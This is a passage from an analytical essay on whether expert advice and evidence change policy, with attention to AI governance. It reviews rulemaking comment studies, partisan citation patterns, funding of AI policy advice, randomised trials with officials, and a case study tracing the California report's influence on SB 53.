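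Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture, because businesses cite less evidence than most other groups do. But they also think industry has an enormous advantage in the media, lobbying and congressional testimony.

The study's conclusion is fair if capture means overwhelming an agency with references. But Wagner's idea concerns the total volume and difficulty of the information, while the study compares citations in comments of equal length. Businesses sent 709 of the comments, more than any other group. A developer could also overwhelm an agency with technical detail about systems that nobody else has studied, so a short list of references may reflect an information advantage.

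The researchers add that companies call for evidence-based policy but make little use of evidence themselves, and that these calls may be a tactic for delay. It is reasonable to hold companies to the standard they set for governments, but their motives can't be inferred from a citation count.

The study's main limitation is that it measures what evidence commenters supplied, not what effect that evidence had. It doesn't examine how commenters used each source, and many of the consultations haven't produced a regulation to compare with the comments.

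### Do comments change the rules?

In other policy fields, early studies found little sign that businesses had more influence than anyone else, but later work by Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues found that they did. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) summarises a 2006 paper by Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee as finding that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Part of the explanation may be who comments, since an agency can't adopt a suggestion that nobody made. In many rulemakings, according to Rossi and Stack (2023), no individual citizens or groups representing the public comment at all.

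According to Tran and colleagues, Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. They have a legal duty to respond to comments, the subject of *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, and courts can strike down a rule if the agency disregarded the record. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to protect their rules in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

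Commenters also prepare for court. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organised interests filed massive comments, apparently to put material on the record for later lawsuits. A think tank that measured its influence by how often final rules mention it would therefore often be counting cases where the agency rejected its advice.

Love's result and the Yackees' are compatible, because businesses could be more likely than other groups to win changes and still not get most of the changes they suggest.

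*When Will They Listen?* reports that agencies made changes in response to 42% of the issues that commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, but substantive requests did so significantly less often. Agencies wrote much longer answers to objections about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy in response to these objections.

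*DOCKET* (2026) used a language model to label 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a comment and a related provision in a final rule. The agency adopted specific phrasing from the comment in 13.8% of pairs, addressed the concern in its own words in another 15.8%, and rejected the suggestion in 35.4%. The rest showed no evidence of influence. The sample contained only provisions that the agency had modified or added, so the success rate across whole rules is probably lower. Agencies adopted commenters' phrasing in 26% of the added provisions and 10.8% of the modified ones. An adviser may therefore do better by pointing out what a draft lacks than by asking officials to rewrite what they already have.

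Fan and Yao's results make it less clear that comments cause agencies to change their rules. They analysed 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and divided the rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, and 52% of the others. But the difference was smaller and inconclusive between obligations within the same rulemaking. Contentious rules may both attract more comments and need more revision. Most of the revised obligations had received no comments. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference to whether the agency revised it.

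Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality begins before the agency responds, because some people are better able than others to find and contest the relevant obligation in a 200-page proposal. It may begin even earlier, since Yackee (2011) argues that interest groups play a key role while officials are still gathering information and drafting the proposal. A request for information about AI lets outsiders formally take part at that stage. Commenters who wait for the draft may find that officials have already settled the main questions.

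Small organisations have some ways to compensate. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* describes the political scientist Maraam Dwidar's finding that coalitions of different kinds of organisation can change policy. A nonprofit that studies AI could have more influence by writing one comment with a trade union and a university than by sending its own.

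### Science that only one party cites

Evidence can also reach one political party but not the other. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang examined the research cited in 49,345 documents from US congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. Only 5–6% of the cited science was common to both sides.

That figure exaggerates the division, because two parties can't share a paper that only one document cites. Even if party made no difference, the expected overlap would be only 12–13%. Among papers cited at least twice, both parties had used 31% of those cited in Congress, compared with an expected 59%. For think tanks, the figures were 21% and 51%. A follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), put the overall overlap at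 6.7%, compared with an expected 14.1%.

The parties work on different subjects, which explains some of the gap. But the gap remained between documents with nearly identical titles. For example, two think tanks' documents on the minimum wage cited 62 papers between them and had only one in common. The left-leaning Urban Institute cited several papers on how the policy distributes gains and losses, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited almost exclusively papers on employment. Both questions are reasonable, but a legislator who read only one of the documents could get accurate information about only half the subject.

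The two sides also differ in how often they cite science. Committee documents were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science when Democrats controlled the committee as when Republicans did, and documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite it as those from right-leaning think tanks. Committee documents include witnesses' written statements, so the difference between committees partly reflects whom each party invites. When control of a committee switched from Republicans to Democrats, its documents contained an average of 196 more scientific citations over the next two years.

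Furnas and colleagues left out centrist and nonpartisan think tanks and didn't examine AI separately. Still, the overlap was low across scientific fields and policy issues, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI to be an exception. Advisers on AI who want their work to still be used after a change of majority should answer the questions each party asks, such as what a safety law would cost small companies and which disasters it might prevent.

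### Who pays for advice on AI

Officials rarely pay for the advice they receive. In AI policy, much of the money for it comes from a small number of philanthropists. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded RAND, 80,000 Hours and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in Congress and federal agencies.

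Critics object that one donor's priorities can then reach an official through a think tank report, a fellow in the office and a career guide that all seem separate, and that this money favours speculative catastrophes over harms people already suffer. Defenders can answer that Congress pays for little technical expertise of its own, that fellows work for the office that hosts them, and that a foundation has no AI products to sell. Having no products to sell is an advantage over corporate funders, but it doesn't answer the worry about concentration, so an official who hears the same view from three groups should check whether they share a funder.

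Companies pay their own policy staff, who write proposals, meet officials and answer consultations. Critics say these staff recommend rules their employer can accept. The reporting duty OpenAI has proposed would bind OpenAI, but a large company can absorb compliance costs that would hurt a smaller rival. The companies' best reply is that they know things about frontier models that nobody else knows, and that an agency that refused to listen would write worse rules. That is a good reason both to hear them and to require them to disclose the evidence behind their claims.

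Company money is harder to see when it goes to outside experts. Companies fund academic research and sponsor academic events, and researchers don't always disclose these ties. A 2024 call for a high standard of evidence in AI policy, for example, did not disclose such ties. When researchers do disclose them, readers can see which claims to check first.

Political spending affects who is in office to receive the advice. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and other investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. It backs candidates who prefer a single national framework to separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

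The objection is that a legislator who expects millions of dollars in hostile advertising may drop a bill before reading any advice about it, so the threat can work even if nobody spends the money. Donors reply that the spending is legal, that voters still decide, and that the other side would otherwise win by default. Anthropic's donation shows that AI companies don't all want the same thing, but it doesn't help people who distrust both groups and have no comparable fund, such as the artists whose letters Tran and colleagues left out.

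### What independence can and cannot mean

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes several roles experts can play. An issue advocate narrows the options by arguing for a particular policy, while an honest broker widens them. A science arbiter answers factual questions and leaves the choice to others.

In the audit example, an issue advocate might argue for immediate audits. A science arbiter would say how often the capability test misses a dangerous ability. An honest broker would explain when each of the three options is best and perhaps suggest a fourth. The official scientific panels on AI are closer to science arbiters, since they mostly report findings and avoid comparing policies.

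Tran and colleagues regard civil society organisations as honest brokers because they cite many kinds of source, and businesses as issue advocates because they cite little and rely on their own experience. I don't think the evidence supports this, since a campaign group could cite fifty research papers, statutes and news stories in favour of a single ban. The two roles differ in which options a commenter endorses, and the researchers acknowledge that their data don't record this. Their suggestion that the roles may belong to particular organisations more than to whole sectors fits the data better, because self-citation varied more between organisations than between types of commenter.

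Issue advocacy isn't dishonest, and a legislature needs advocates who will look for the best case for each option. But an advocate who claims only to be reporting the science misleads readers, who don't know that the advocate has already removed the other options. Pielke calls this stealth issue advocacy. It can happen in a university or a charity as easily as in a company.

Independence can mean that the funder can't change or suppress the findings, that the adviser discloses who paid, and that outsiders can check the evidence. An adviser may meet one of these conditions and fail another. METR, for example, could disagree with Anthropic in public, but Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see. Independence can't mean having no values or no income, because even an honest broker has to decide which options deserve space, and many of the people who understand frontier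 models best have worked for the companies that build them.

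## Do officials change policy when they are shown evidence?

An official can trust an adviser and accept the evidence but still not act on it. A randomised trial can measure how often this happens, which citation counts can't. Researchers choose by lottery which officials receive the evidence, then compare what the two groups do.

The answer depends on whether researchers measure officials' beliefs, their stated intentions, or the policies they adopt. A mayor who reads that reminder letters make people pay their taxes might believe it and tell an interviewer she plans to send some, but never send any.

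### What officials will pay for research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Brazilian mayors suit this kind of research because they have a lot of personal power over local policy.

For the experiment on beliefs, researchers recruited 764 officials, about half of them mayors, during breaks at conferences in 2017 and 2018. Each official guessed how much an early childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. The average guess was 0.42 standard deviations (a unit for comparing test scores), about twice the gain from an extra year of high school in Brazil.

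The officials could then give up lottery tickets to learn what a real study had found. Each had 100 tickets for a trip to the United States and named the most they would give up. A computer drew a random price, and they bought the result at that price only if their bid was at least as high, so they had no reason to bid more or less than the result was worth to them. The average bid was 45 tickets, which the researchers value at about US$36. That shows the officials were curious about the findings, but they were spending their own tickets, and a town might not spend its budget in the same way.

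The price was usually zero, so most officials saw a result whatever they had bid. On average, they combined it with their earlier guess like this:

new belief ≈ ⅔ × old belief + ⅓ × study's result

An official who expected a gain of 0.4 and then learned that a study had found 0.1 would move to about 0.3, though individuals varied widely. About 28% didn't change their estimate, 15% moved away from the study's result, and 13% moved past it. Some of this variation is probably due to rounding, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1.

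The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but apparently not enough. A study in Colombia had 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica. Under simplifying assumptions, officials should have given it about 11 times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much. Whether a study came from the United States or a developing country made no clear difference to the weight they gave it.

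Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials discounted bad news about the programme. They report that Vivalt and Coville, who ran a similar experiment at World Bank workshops, found a stronger response to good news than to bad. Both teams found that officials paid too little attention to how precise a result was. This is a concern for advice on AI, where estimates often have wide ranges. An official might, for example, remember METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic but forget the interval around it.

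### Clicks, intentions and draft bills

At the end of the Brazilian experiment, officials could bid for practical advice on how to run an early childhood programme. Officials who had become more optimistic because of the research bid more, which suggests they were more interested in acting, but nobody checked whether they started a programme.

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) lists several other experiments that measure only what officials would do in theory. Toma and Bell had 192 employees of American federal agencies assess the value of hypothetical government programmes. Mehmood and colleagues studied AI training for 301 deputy ministers in Pakistan and measured their support for AI in policy. An official gives up nothing by approving of a hypothetical programme, so these answers may be a poor guide to what the official would do with a real budget.

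At least one trial has tested outreach about AI policy. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some emails gave expert information, some told a story, and others only described the think tank, for comparison. Each email also emphasised either technological competition or ethics.

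Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 5 offices in 100 had responded to the plain email, a 28% increase would bring that to 6.4. The trial counted clicking a link, registering for a webinar or attending one as engagement, so it measured interest and not whether anyone's views or votes changed.

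*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives one of the stories used in the emails to legislators, the wrongful arrest of a man named Robert Williams because of facial recognition. It also reports that legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more, though the others probably need the information most. The emails went out in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Legislators now hear about AI constantly, so another email about it might get much less attention.

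Legislators of both parties engaged equally with economic and ethical framings, but that may not hold for other material. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) tested messages to state legislators about harmful childhood experiences and found that the effects depended on party.

A trial with the US Congress came closer to policy. Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) offered randomly chosen congressional offices help from researchers on child and family issues, and reported the trial in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*. The programme finds researchers who study what an office is already working on, such as the opioid crisis. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten offices made 79 requests for evidence in an earlier pilot.

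Legislators in the programme introduced 23% more bills that referred to research evidence, one of its designers reports in Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024). Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* provides a rare measurement of conceptual use, reporting that the legislators' offices also came to place 7% more value on research as a way of understanding problems.

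The 23% is harder to interpret because most bills never become law, and a staffer can add a line about evidence to a bill the legislator already wanted. The trial shows that contact with researchers changed what legislators wrote, but it doesn't show that government action changed as a result.

### Reminder letters in Brazil

Hjort and colleagues' other experiment tested whether evidence changed policy. In late 2016, 1,818 mayors came to a convention in Brasília before starting their terms. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on increasing tax revenue. An instructor described several randomised trials in which reminder letters made people more likely to pay their taxes. In Peru, a simple letter had raised compliance by 10%, and a letter adding that most people pay on time had raised it by 20%. Those who attended also received a short policy brief.

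Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the comparison group, 32% of municipalities were sending reminders. Attending the session raised that by about 10 percentage points, to roughly 42%. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points.

Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised adoption by about 4 percentage points. An organisation that invited 100 mayors could expect about four more towns to send reminders, which is still a good result for a 45-minute talk.

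The session also had a lasting effect on beliefs. People in municipalities whose mayors had attended gave estimates of the letters' effect that were about 20% closer to the figure the instructor had presented. This was true of tax officials as well as mayors, so the information had spread inside town halls.

Hjort and colleagues can't be sure that the research persuaded the mayors. Some may have just learned that such letters exist, and a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The invitation also came from a municipal association that the mayors trusted, together with researchers from well-known universities, so someone the mayors didn't know might have had less success with the same slides.

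### Why American cities dropped changes that worked

The Brazilian mayors heard about research done elsewhere. Most of the American cities that ran experiments on their own residents didn't keep what they had tested, though officials might be expected to respond more strongly to local evidence.

Between 2015 and 2019, a consultancy called the Behavioural Insights Team helped 30 cities test small changes to letters, emails and texts. In one trial, people with unpaid traffic fines received either the usual letter or a simpler one. On average across the trials, the changes raised the share of people who did what the city wanted, such as paying a bill, from about 15% to 17%. City staff had helped design each message and had already cleared it with lawyers and managers. Afterwards, the consultancy gave the staff a short report on the results.

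DellaVigna and colleagues spent a year contacting every department involved. Cities had adopted 20 of the 73 tested changes, or 27%. The researchers had asked 118 people, including academics, government workers and staff of similar consultancies, to predict the results.

| Trials | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| All 73 | 32% | 27% |
| Change had no effect or a negative one | 11% | 25% |
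| Positive effect, but possibly due to chance | 23% | 25% |
| Positive effect, probably not due to chance | 47% | 30% |
| City had not sent such a message before | 30% | 12% |
| City already sent the message | 41% | 67% |

In the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022) wrote that experts "over-estimate the extent of evidence-based adoption". The experts overestimated how much the evidence would affect which changes cities kept. They predicted a gap of 36 points between the adoption rates of changes with clear benefits and those with none, but the actual gap was 5. Their prediction of the overall adoption rate was only 5 points too high, a difference small enough to be chance, and DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) later described it as comparable to the actual rate.

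The experts also underestimated the factor that mattered most, which was whether the city was already sending the message before the test. Cities kept the new wording two-thirds of the time when they had tested it in an existing message, but they kept new messages in only 6 of 52 cases. The experts expected a difference of 11 percentage points, and the actual difference was 55.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia, the tendency of an organisation to keep doing what it already does. If a city already sends a letter every year, somebody has the job of sending it and only the wording has to change, whereas if the letter was created for the trial, somebody has to find staff time and approval to send it again. In the other 46 cases with a new message, the city sent no version of it.

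This also helps to explain why the strength of the evidence seemed to matter little. Most of the trials involved new messages, which cities usually stopped using whether or not they had worked. Among the 21 changes to existing messages, cities adopted 9 of the 10 with clearly positive results and 5 of the other 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that officials use evidence when acting on it is easy.

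Cost is a less likely explanation, because the gap was as large for emails and texts, which cost almost nothing to send, as it was for paper. The gap also appears between trials in the same city, so it can't be explained only by better-run cities having more existing messages.

The comparison between new and existing messages wasn't itself randomised. A department may care more about a letter it has sent for years than about one a consultant suggested. DellaVigna and colleagues reply that setting up a new message for a trial takes more enthusiasm than testing an existing one. That is reasonable, but enthusiasm for a trial can fade once the consultants leave.

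Evidence from other settings offers some support. Kremer and colleagues found that US government-funded development projects were three times as likely to spread widely if they used an existing distribution network, though such projects may also have been cheaper. DellaVigna and colleagues also re-analysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session persuaded more of the towns that already sent letters. This estimate is very imprecise, and a different model fits the data about as well.

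The researchers then asked city officials what would help them adopt a successful change. Officials rated priority from senior decision-makers as most helpful, and reminders and stronger evidence as least helpful. One explained that if evaluation isn't part of what a manager expects, "it falls off their priority list". Across the 73 trials, cities achieved an average improvement of 0.9 percentage points, compared with the 2.7 they would have achieved by keeping every change that had a positive effect.

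### Do these results apply to advanced AI?

The policies in these trials were cheap, easy to reverse, already tested and not very controversial. Most decisions about advanced AI have few of these advantages.

A reminder letter costs a town very little, whereas requiring independent audits costs companies money and a halt to frontier development would cost far more. Governments may respond to evidence about AI even less often than cities did, because costly measures attract opposition. But costly measures also get attention from senior people, which the city officials said they lacked. A president is unlikely to forget about a treaty with China just because it was in nobody's job description.

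A mayor who regrets sending letters can stop the next year, but some choices about AI, such as letting a company build a system that nobody can control, may be permanent. Officials should want more evidence before taking a step they can't reverse, so a slow response doesn't always mean they are ignoring the evidence. A reporting rule is more like the letters, because a legislature can repeal it.

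The lack of testing is probably the biggest difference. The Brazilian instructor could tell mayors that letters had raised tax compliance by about 12%. Nobody can give a legislator a similar figure for the harm an audit law prevents, because no government has run randomised trials of such laws. The evidence on AI mostly describes the problem, such as what a model can do in a test, and a legislator has to infer a remedy from it. The American officials' low rating for stronger evidence doesn't carry over to AI, because the survey asked them about changes that had already proved successful.

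Reminder letters also faced no organized opposition. American AI policymaking seemed bipartisan at first but then divided along party lines, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025). On the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy*, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi reports that party alignment already affects which AI policies appear in which states. When a legislator's party has taken a position, changing the legislator's mind may not change the vote. None of the trials covers this situation, so their results may overestimate what a good briefing on AI can achieve.

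There are also too few national governments to repeat the Brazilian trial on AI policy. Researchers would need about 350 governments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in adoption from 32% to 42%, even if every government invited attended, and the United Nations has only 193 members. No experiment could detect a 10-point increase in the chance that the US or Chinese government makes a good decision, though such an increase could do more good than all the reminder letters in Brazil.

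Without a comparison group, it is easy to credit advice with changes that would have happened anyway. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that support for AI regulation rose from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023 among Republican local officials, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Anyone who had briefed Republican officials during that year and surveyed them before and after might have attributed the increase to the briefings.

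Trials on AI policy are still possible where there are many officials or many bills. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 members of a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and randomly chose four for each legislator, so he could compare how the same person treated bills with and without a briefing. American states now consider enough AI bills for a researcher to repeat this trial with votes as the outcome.

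### Fitting advice into existing procedures

Officials are more likely to act on advice when they can carry it out through something they already do. This is probably the lesson that applies best to AI, because it depends on how organisations work and not on any feature of letters. Suppose a government wants to know when AI agents break into computer systems. If companies already have to report cyberattacks, the agency that collects the reports could add a question about AI to its form. A separate register of AI incidents might collect better information, but it would need its own staff and a budget that someone would have to defend every year.

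Many proposals for advanced AI are necessarily new, because no existing office tracks where all the chips are or inspects frontier developers' training runs. The American results suggest that even a successful pilot of such a scheme could end when the project team leaves. The scheme's designers could decide before the pilot who will run it afterwards, and write that person's duties and budget into the law. Nobody has tested whether this works, but it addresses the step at which the cities failed.

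The same problem affects if-then commitments, because an agency has to start something new when the trigger condition is met. The agency would probably do better if it already ran a small audit each year and only had to expand it.

Starting with the official's own work also seems likely to help, as it did in Congress. In the survey of local officials, 57% thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. A general briefing on AI risk would give most of them nothing to do. But a city technology department about to renew a software contract could immediately use advice on which security terms to include.

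Adoption may depend on staff as well as procedures. Cities adopted 33% of the changes when a staff member who had worked on the trial was still in the department, and 19% when everyone involved had left. The difference could be due to chance. Dafoe's argument about trusted advisers implies a difference in this direction, but the evidence is much too weak to confirm his estimate that 80% of the value of research lies outside the written product.

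Fitting advice to existing procedures has a drawback when the procedures are wrong. A regulator that already collects reports on the computing power used in pretraining will find it easy to add another compute threshold, even if capabilities have started to come from sources other than pretraining. An adviser may then have to recommend the harder change, and should expect to spend more time working out who will carry it out than improving the evidence for it.

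## Has advice changed what governments do about AI?

Researchers can't randomly choose which governments get a report on chips or frontier models. A claim that advice changed a government's decision on AI is about one case, and it depends on what that government would have done without the advice. Nobody can observe that, so the evidence has to come from dates, drafts and people's accounts of what they did.

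The usual way to test whether advice influenced a policy is a method political scientists call process tracing. A researcher breaks the supposed influence into steps, such as an official reading a report, changing a draft and defending the change to colleagues. They then check whether the documents support each step and whether something else could explain it.

### Four tests for a claim of influence

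A claim that advice changed a decision is more convincing if it passes these tests:

- Timing: the advice came before the decision.
- Resemblance: the decision matches the advice in specific details.
- Acknowledgement: the decision-makers say they used the advice.
- Rival explanations: lobbying, elections, earlier policy and other advisers account for the decision less well.

Advice can't have changed a decision that was made before it was given. Advice that came first is only weak evidence of influence, because some report comes before almost every decision. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this kind of check a "hoop" test. An odd detail that appears in both the advice and the decision is stronger evidence, because it is unlikely to be a coincidence. Van Evera called this a "smoking gun" test. A lack of resemblance doesn't rule out influence, since advice can change an official's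 mind without any sign of it appearing in the text.

How far a piece of evidence should move a reader depends on how likely it would be either way:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the advice mattered ÷ chance of the evidence if it didn't)

Suppose a reader starts at even odds that the advice mattered. To use invented numbers, a sentence copied from a report might turn up in 80% of cases where the advice mattered and 5% of cases where it didn't. The ratio is 16, so finding such a sentence should raise the reader's estimate that the advice mattered to about 94%. A politician's public thanks might turn up in 90% of cases where the advice mattered and 60% where it didn't, because thanking experts is good politics. That ratio is only 1.5, so the thanks should raise the estimate from 50% to only 60%.

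Anyone who claims that advice changed what a government did also has to specify what changed. A sentence copied from a report into a law is strong evidence that someone drafting the law used the report, but much weaker evidence that the law exists because of the report.

### Oxford's account of its own influence

British universities have a financial reason to document their influence. They submit case studies of their impact outside academia to the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that helps determine how much public money each university gets. The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study from the 2021 assessment, covers the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom led until it closed in 2024.

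The case study gives three examples of influence on British AI policy:

- Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the institute, gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which recommended a standing commission on AI.
- Bostrom gave evidence to a House of Lords committee in 2017. It recommended more funding for PhD places, and that applicants for AI research grants show they understand how others might misuse their work.
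- An all-party parliamentary group quoted Allan Dafoe, then recommended looking at AI both nationally and internationally.

None of these was a government decision. The two committees could only make recommendations, and an all-party group is an informal gathering of politicians who share an interest.

Even if these claims are only about influence on recommendations, some are stronger than others. The advice on misuse resembles the institute's research, which included a 2017 workshop on malicious uses of AI. But almost any computer science department would have asked for more PhD places, and the all-party group's recommendation is too general to be traced to anyone's influence. The Lords committee also heard from dozens of other witnesses and received more than 200 written submissions.

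The government never set up the standing commission that the Commons committee wanted. In 2018 it created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body with some of the same tasks. But in 2017 the Royal Society and the British Academy had called for a new body to oversee the use of data, and the Conservative Party's manifesto had promised a commission on data ethics. Both proposals match the Centre more closely than the committee's does. The case study therefore provides moderate evidence that the institute influenced parliamentary committees, and almost none that it had changed a government decision by the end of 2020.

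Oxford lists *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, the source of the twelve desiderata, among the six works behind the impact, but none of the three policy examples mentions it.

The best-supported claim in the case study is that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* influenced Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder that had committed about $115 million since 2015 to reducing risks from advanced AI. Its chief executive publicly named the book as one of the things that had persuaded him the risk was important. Such a statement from someone who controls a budget is much better evidence of influence than a citation by a committee that cites widely. Open Philanthropy later funded a think tank whose staff went on to work on American chip policy.

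### California: a veto, a report and a new law

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener on models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence.

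Experts gave Governor Gavin Newsom contradictory advice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI scientists, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, another leading AI scientist, publicly opposed it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. On the same day, an announcement from the Governor of California (2024) named Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to help the state develop better rules. So Newsom picked these advisers after making his decision, and at least one of them had agreed with the veto.

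The three led the working group that published a draft of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025, received over 60 responses, and released the final version on 17 June. Bommasani and colleagues argued neither for nor against any bill, but their recommendations were specific enough to compare with SB 53, the law that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The table uses the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the committee's summary.

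| The working group's advice | What SB 53 does | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers' safety practices public | Large developers publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments | Close |
| Publish how developers get their data and how people use their models | Nothing on either | None |
| Expand outside assessment and protect independent researchers from legal threats | Large developers disclose how far they used outside assessors, but needn't use any; no protection for researchers | Weak |
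| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger | Partial |
| Combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report | Close |
| Focus on danger beyond what existing technology already creates | Leaves out risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere | Close |
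| Don't rely on computing power alone, and be ready to replace the measure | Sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue; a state department recommends changes each year | Partial |

#### Which parts came after the report

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the working group had published even a draft of its report. The bill at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. Both had been in SB 1047, so they can't have come from the working group.

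The duties to publish safety information and report incidents were added to SB 53 in early July, about three weeks after the final report. That timing is consistent with the report having influenced them, but Wiener already knew of such duties. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to publish redacted safety records and report safety incidents. New York's legislature also passed a similar bill on 12 June, five days before the California report came out. Wiener could probably have written most of SB 53 without the report.

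#### What the drafters copied

The law's wording is the strongest evidence that the report had some effect. One of the law's opening findings repeats the working group's fourth principle word for word. Another repeats the group's list of ways to increase transparency, but without the words "third-party evaluations". These matches can't be a coincidence, although opening findings impose no duties on anyone.

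A less obvious match, in the criteria for choosing a threshold, matters more in practice. The working group wanted policymakers to consider how early a developer can know that a rule applies to it, how easily the quantity can be measured, and whether outsiders can check it. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to weigh much the same criteria when it recommends changes, and uses the working group's phrase "external verifiability". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an 8 July version of the bill that already included these criteria. They are technical enough that few people outside the working group would have proposed them together.

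The exclusion of publicly available information is also in line with the working group's advice to concentrate on marginal risk. But the September analysis lists it among the changes legislators made "to address opposition concerns", so it may match the report only because the industry wanted the same thing.

#### What happened to the audits

In July the committee added annual outside audits to the bill, starting in 2030 to give auditors time to prepare. The committee credited the working group's recommendations on outside assessment. By September legislators had removed the audits and the whistleblower protection for contractors. They had also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The Attorney General lost the power to update the threshold, so changing it now requires a new vote of the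 legislature.

Over these two months, the expert recommendation that would have cost companies the most entered the bill with the report's support, and opponents got it removed. The recommendations that survived are mostly for developers to publish or report information. Many of the largest developers had already promised to do some of this in their safety frameworks.

Newsom has since signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessment of AI safety risks, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The framework is close to what the working group wanted. McNerney introduced the bill in February 2025, before the draft report, so the report can't have prompted the bill but may have helped it pass.

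#### Why Newsom signed this one

The law's findings mention the report twice, and the Governor of California (2025) called SB 53 "responsive to the recommendations in the report". The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* goes further and describes the bill as enacting the recommendations. But Newsom and Wiener both had reasons to give the experts credit. Newsom had commissioned the report. Wiener needed Newsom, who had already vetoed one of his bills, to sign this one, and it would have been awkward for Newsom to reject a bill that quoted his own working group.

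Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 is a reason to doubt that expert analysis was decisive. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The same objection applies to SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. The working group had also warned against thresholds based on a company's general size, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of a small but influential company. By most estimates, DeepSeek's R1 model took far less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so SB 53 wouldn't have covered it.

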